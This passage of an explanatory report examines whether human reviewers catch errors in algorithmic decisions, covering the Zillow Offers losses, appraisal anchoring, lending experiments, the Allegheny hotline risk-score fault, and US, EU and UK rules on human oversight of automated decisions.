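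Zillow Offers also had to predict a home's price several months ahead, while a Zestimate estimates today's price. And Zillow bought only the homes whose owners accepted its offers, which were not a random sample of the homes it valued. Suppose it makes offers on 100 homes worth $300,000 each, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. The offers are right on average, but if 40 of the owners with high offers accept and only 10 of those with low offers do, Zillow overpays by an average of $12,000 per home it buys. Each owner was in effect reviewing Zillow's valuation, with excellent additional information about the house and a financial reason to accept high offers and refuse low ones.

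Sales results came too late to prevent this. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, so it was buying homes about three times as fast as it was finding out whether earlier purchases had been good.

### Prices that follow estimates, and appraisals that follow prices

The sale price is a less reliable check on a valuation if buyers and sellers have read the valuation. In 2022, the economists Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied this using Zillow's updates to its algorithm. An update changes a home's Zestimate although nothing about the home has changed, so any later effect on the sale probably comes from the estimate. They found that the changes in Zestimates did affect listing and selling outcomes. Zillow also quickly revised the Zestimates for the home and comparable ones after a listing or sale.

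An error could therefore reinforce itself, but the researchers' simulations suggest that it fades, because each step passes on only part of the change. Hypothetically, if 40% of an error survived each round, a $10,000 error would shrink to $4,000, then $1,600. A buyer who checks the Zestimate against recent sales nearby may still be comparing it with prices that earlier Zestimates partly influenced. For the same reason, an AVM's published error rate may slightly understate its true error.

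A lender can also ask an appraiser for an opinion. In the United States, the appraiser for a home purchase normally knows the price the buyer and seller have agreed on. In a 2015 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Paul Calem, Lauren Lambie-Hanson and Leonard Nakamura found that about 30% of the appraisals in their sample exactly equalled that price and fewer than 10% were below it. If appraisers judged homes independently of the agreed price, and were as likely to come in low as high, about half of the appraisals should have been below it and exact matches should have been rare.

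Some of this agreement is reasonable. A newly negotiated price is good evidence of a house's value, and an appraiser who estimates $398,000 for a house under contract at $400,000 has no strong reason to insist on the difference. But an appraisal below the contract price can stop a sale that the buyer, the seller, the agents and often the loan officer want to complete. The clustering alone doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from sensible use of evidence, from anchoring or from pressure.

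When the automated valuation model (AVM), the contract and the appraisal agree on a home's value, a loan officer can learn less from that agreement than if the three were independent, because all three may partly reflect the same asking price.

### Lenders with a slider

To test whether people's discretion improves a model's decisions, researchers would ideally give discretion to some people and withhold it from others. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) persuaded a credit-information company to do this with 428 lenders, which were businesses that supply goods to other firms and let them pay later. The company's neural network classified each lender's customers as likely to pay on time or late, and turned the result into a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to move the limit up or down to reflect their expertise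 and private information.

Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations than they had before, an increase of 18% relative to the control group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers, so the adjustments contained useful information on average.

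Nearly all of this benefit came from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. A supplier who has dealt with a small workshop for years may know that its owner is ill or that it has just won a contract, and no database would contain either fact. For public companies and private firms on social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. The network's predictions for these customers seem to have already reflected what the lenders knew.

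Where lenders were competing for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risks but larger future orders. These overrides were bad if judged only by late payment, but a supplier may have made them deliberately to win business, since the model predicted payment and the supplier also cared about sales. Costello and colleagues could not observe the lenders' motives, and their experiment was too short to show long-run effects. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

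The control group could still ignore the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending with a sharper contrast, between human underwriting and an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complicated ones.

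In the slider experiment, by contrast, people were most useful in the most obscure cases. A complicated case gives a human reviewer an advantage only if the reviewer knows something about it that the model doesn't. Suppliers often have long relationships with their customers, while a car-loan underwriter may have little information beyond the application. Lack of knowledge was probably not the only problem in car lending, because the gap was also wider around approval thresholds where the underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

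Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers made their decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation. They added more profit when the decision used more soft information, meaning impressions and facts that are hard to record in a database, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's.

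Urging users to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically may also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers who were urged to do this made more accurate and fairer decisions. Cognitive forcing had mostly failed to raise overall accuracy among lay people who had only the information on the screen. Loan officers at work may have had better grounds for questioning a recommendation.

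### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The most direct evidence on whether professionals resist a faulty system comes from outside medicine and lending. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

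A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros instead of real values, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Nobody could ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared both the displayed and corrected scores with what staff had done up to December 2017.

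The system influenced which families staff investigated. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk families before they had the system and 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they also used their own judgment when its scores were wrong. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. That judgment seems to have been sound, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

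Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all families marked as mandatory. Declining a correct flag was not necessarily an error, because the score measured only risk, and staff also had to consider the details of the call, recent investigations and how many cases the county could handle.

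Staff may have decided from the call and the family's records, giving the score little weight when it conflicted with these, rather than spotting that the score was wrong. This explanation fits well with the finding that, among families who should have been marked as mandatory, the share investigated was about the same whatever score appeared on the screen. Staff also do not seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the screen had listed the values behind each score, since they would have seen a row of zeros for a family with a long history. It is equally possible that staff would have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

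The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because information about a family can change as a case develops, for example when investigators identify a different adult as the abuser. If an investigation added damaging facts to the file, the recalculated score would be higher, and staff would seem to have foreseen a risk that nobody had yet recorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had much less effect than the fault.

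These reviewers had three advantages. They heard the call, which was not an input to the model. They could open the administrative records that the model was processing incorrectly and see the correct entries. They had also learned to judge cases before the score was introduced. Because the same reviewers had all three advantages at once, the data cannot show which of them mattered. The county could easily preserve access to the calls and records, but experience of working without the score will disappear as new staff replace the old.

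## What the law requires of human reviewers

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could reject some wrong risk scores because they had heard the calls and could open the families' records. Few laws guarantee reviewers this kind of information. Most put duties on the organisation that makes or uses the software, and some require a person to step in only when somebody complains. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

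| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must make that possible | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for medical decision support | Independently review the basis of a recommendation | The software's developer | Yes, since 2016 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | The developer and the organisation using the system | No. Starts in December 2027 for credit scores and August 2028 for medical devices |
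| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Reconsider an automated decision when the person affected asks | The organisation that makes the decision | Yes, since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or reconsider it on request | The organisation that makes the decision | Yes, since February 2026 |
| US rule on automated valuation models | Nothing; the rule is about controls on the model | Lenders and companies that package mortgages for investors | Yes, since October 2025 |
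| US reconsideration of value | Reassess an appraisal using the borrower's evidence | The lender | For loans sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, since August 2024 |

### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals if it meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision without dictating it. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

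The FDA's advice on meeting the last condition covers four of the five checks a user might want to make. The FDA advises developers to identify the inputs and point out missing or unexpected values. Developers should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it was built on and how well it did in validation studies. A display that followed this advice would show a nurse that nobody had recorded a patient's oxygen supply, instead of silently counting the patient as breathing room air. The advice leaves the fifth check, whether the output is plausible, to the professional.

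One of the FDA's examples shows how much a developer has to disclose. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its users have the time and training to assess the evidence, but the FDA still classes it as a device because its developer has not made clear which facts the program takes from the patient's record, how the cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

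The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. They do not have to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The biggest change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even in such cases. The FDA has not said how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

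The FDA also does not regulate some risk scores as devices, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley. One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

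Developers also have more freedom in how they describe a model. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that they may now summarise the model's general approach, optionally including its logic. This makes it easier for complex models to qualify, but a physician would learn very little about one patient's score from "machine learning on hospital records". The FDA separately recommends showing relevant facts about the patient. It also now warns developers against information overload, which seems wise given how people did when they could see a model's weights in the New York apartment experiments.

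### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, and alerts like Epic's seem to fit that description. The 2022 guidance reached much the same result through the condition that software must only support a decision. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

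The FDA bases this policy on automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that the FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. One article is weak support, but the concern is sound, since wrong advice has misled clinicians in several later experiments. Some of those clinicians had plenty of time, which is a problem for the exemption because it leaves the clinician as the main safeguard whenever a decision is not urgent.

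Software that advises patients or their carers is a device no matter how well it explains its advice, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of it. The 2026 guidance added no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

### The European AI Act

In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review it. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is "high-risk", and human involvement does not affect that classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of draft official guidelines. The Act instead makes human oversight one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

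The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires developers to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still followed wrong advice.

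The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) adds a duty for the organisation using the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful review needs, but neither mentions time. A bank could give its loan officers a clear manual, good training and an override button, then allow them 20 seconds per application. A regulator might argue that these officers lack the necessary support, but the bank could dispute this.

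The high-risk uses listed in the European Union's *Annex III* include judging an individual's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and prioritising emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that credit scores for mortgages count as high-risk, even when a credit agency produces the score and a bank uses it. Systems that only value collateral do not. The law could therefore require human oversight of the credit score in a mortgage file but not of the automated valuation in the same file.

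According to the European Commission, the health-insurance entry does not cover claims handling either. A European insurer using an AI version of Cigna's refusal system could therefore probably avoid Article 14, although the rules on public healthcare might apply if the insurer acted for a public authority.

Some narrow exemptions can depend partly on human review. For example, an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. However, having a summary makes it tempting to skip that review.

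Most clinical software falls under a different provision of the Act. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs an independent assessment before sale, and a sepsis score would usually need one. The rules for these devices take effect on the later date.

The National Law Review reports that the oversight rules for credit scoring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and set 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules, because a system already in use when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private bank that introduced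 a credit model in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting Article 14.

The same regulation weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements for products such as medical devices where other EU law gives equal protection, so the oversight rules for clinical software may change again before they take effect.

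### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

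Organisations could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the software recommends. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice blocked another way of avoiding the rule. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA were right, applicants might get no explanation from either company, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

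This test measures the score's influence on the lender, not whether the lender was right to follow it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. That might happen because loan officers never look at the file, or because they review it carefully and agree with an accurate score. The SCHUFA ruling applies to the agency either way.

In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might be. If the agency claims that the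 information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Suppose an agency tells an applicant that one fewer unpaid bill would have led to approval. The applicant may know that the bill was paid, or that it belonged to someone else with the same name. Neither the agency nor the lender's reviewer is likely to know this. But this explanation, like others, would not show whether the score is accurate.

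### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. To judge whether there was any, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

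The Act also allows more automation than the European rule. A lender can generally let software make the whole decision if it tells applicants and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, so a hospital has less freedom than a bank.

A lender could make good use of its staff's time by moving them from routine review to appeals. With 1,000 hours of staff time, it could spend six minutes on each of 10,000 applications, or five hours on each of 200 that applicants contest. Applicants who contest a decision also supply new facts. But nobody would look at the mistakes that applicants did not notice or lacked the confidence to challenge, and few people appeal when they are wrongly granted a loan.

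### House valuations

The American rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) does not require anyone to review individual estimates. Lenders must test the models on random samples and have controls to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with anti-discrimination law. These requirements are suited to finding errors that no loan officer could detect from a single file. They do little to protect a buyer whose house has an unusual fault, because a model can pass all its tests and still be badly wrong about that house.

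The rule does not apply when a licensed appraiser uses an AVM while preparing an appraisal. Like the exemption for medical software, this exemption relies on a professional to form an independent opinion. An appraiser who sees the model's figure first may find this difficult, as estate agents did after seeing a listing price.

Borrowers can check some of this work. For a first mortgage on a home, a lender must give the applicant a copy of any appraisal or other written valuation, including an AVM's report. An applicant who thinks an appraisal is wrong can ask for a reconsideration of value, and the lender then sends the applicant's evidence to the appraiser. In 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began requiring lenders to offer this, and a borrower can submit up to five other sales for comparison. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, adopted a similar requirement that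 year and rescinded it in March 2025.

This procedure is a good way to find missed bathrooms and badly chosen comparables, but it mostly corrects valuations that are too low. A borrower who wants the loan has little reason to report that the appraisal is $40,000 too high. The procedure also depends on an appraiser having made a judgment that they can reconsider. If the lender used only an AVM, it may have to order an appraisal before anyone can answer the borrower.

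### Responsibility without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the Lending Club experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can judge an algorithm's advice well and correct its errors, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do.

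In Green's view, such policies can be worse than useless because they legitimise systems that should not be in use. Instead of defending a flawed risk score on its merits, a government agency can point out that an official makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

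The argument also applies outside government. A nurse who sees dozens of false sepsis alerts and then dismisses a true one has made an identifiable mistake. The people who chose the alert threshold may have made that mistake nearly inevitable, but no single patient's record will show this. Gaube and colleagues warn about this illusion of control, which makes the nurse a poor choice to hold responsible.

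Many experiments support Green by showing that people correct too few errors. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, bank staff could see a model's bias and were still influenced by it. But the Allegheny staff resisted many wrong scores, so whether people can oversee a system depends on what they know and can look up. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that requires knowing whether an agency would have abandoned or improved a system if it could not have promised human oversight.

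### What else reviewers are for

One reply to Green is that finding errors is only part of a reviewer's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that people may have in automated decisions. Besides correcting mistakes, a person can protect the dignity of those affected, give reasons for a decision or be accountable for it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want and then design for it, because a person who is good at one may be poorly suited to another.

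Someone refused a mortgage may reasonably want to explain an unusual year to a person, even if the lender's model is more accurate than its staff. Hearing applicants out treats them as more than data, and an appeal may reveal facts the model did not have. These reasons justify human involvement only if the reviewer listens and can change the result, unlike a call-centre worker who must repeat the score.

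Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place their duties on developers and on the organisations that use the systems, so a bank that denied its reviewers authority would itself be breaking the law once the rules apply. This partly addresses Green's worry about blame, but an employer could still discipline the loan officer, and a patient could still sue the physician.

The other reply is to accept most of Green's criticism and ask for proof that oversight works. Green also proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight will work, and win approval after public review. Gaube and colleagues likewise define effective oversight by its results, as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. None of the rules described here explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs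 its reviewers catch.

For many yes-or-no outputs, such a test need not be large. By the formula used earlier to size the test of a risk score, about 19 wrong outputs would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 30%. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a hospital would need to establish the right answer for about 380 cases, and it could use the correct outputs among them to measure how often the reviewer overrides good advice. A lender would find this harder, because it could check its refusals only by lending to a random few applicants it would otherwise have refused and accepting that some would default.
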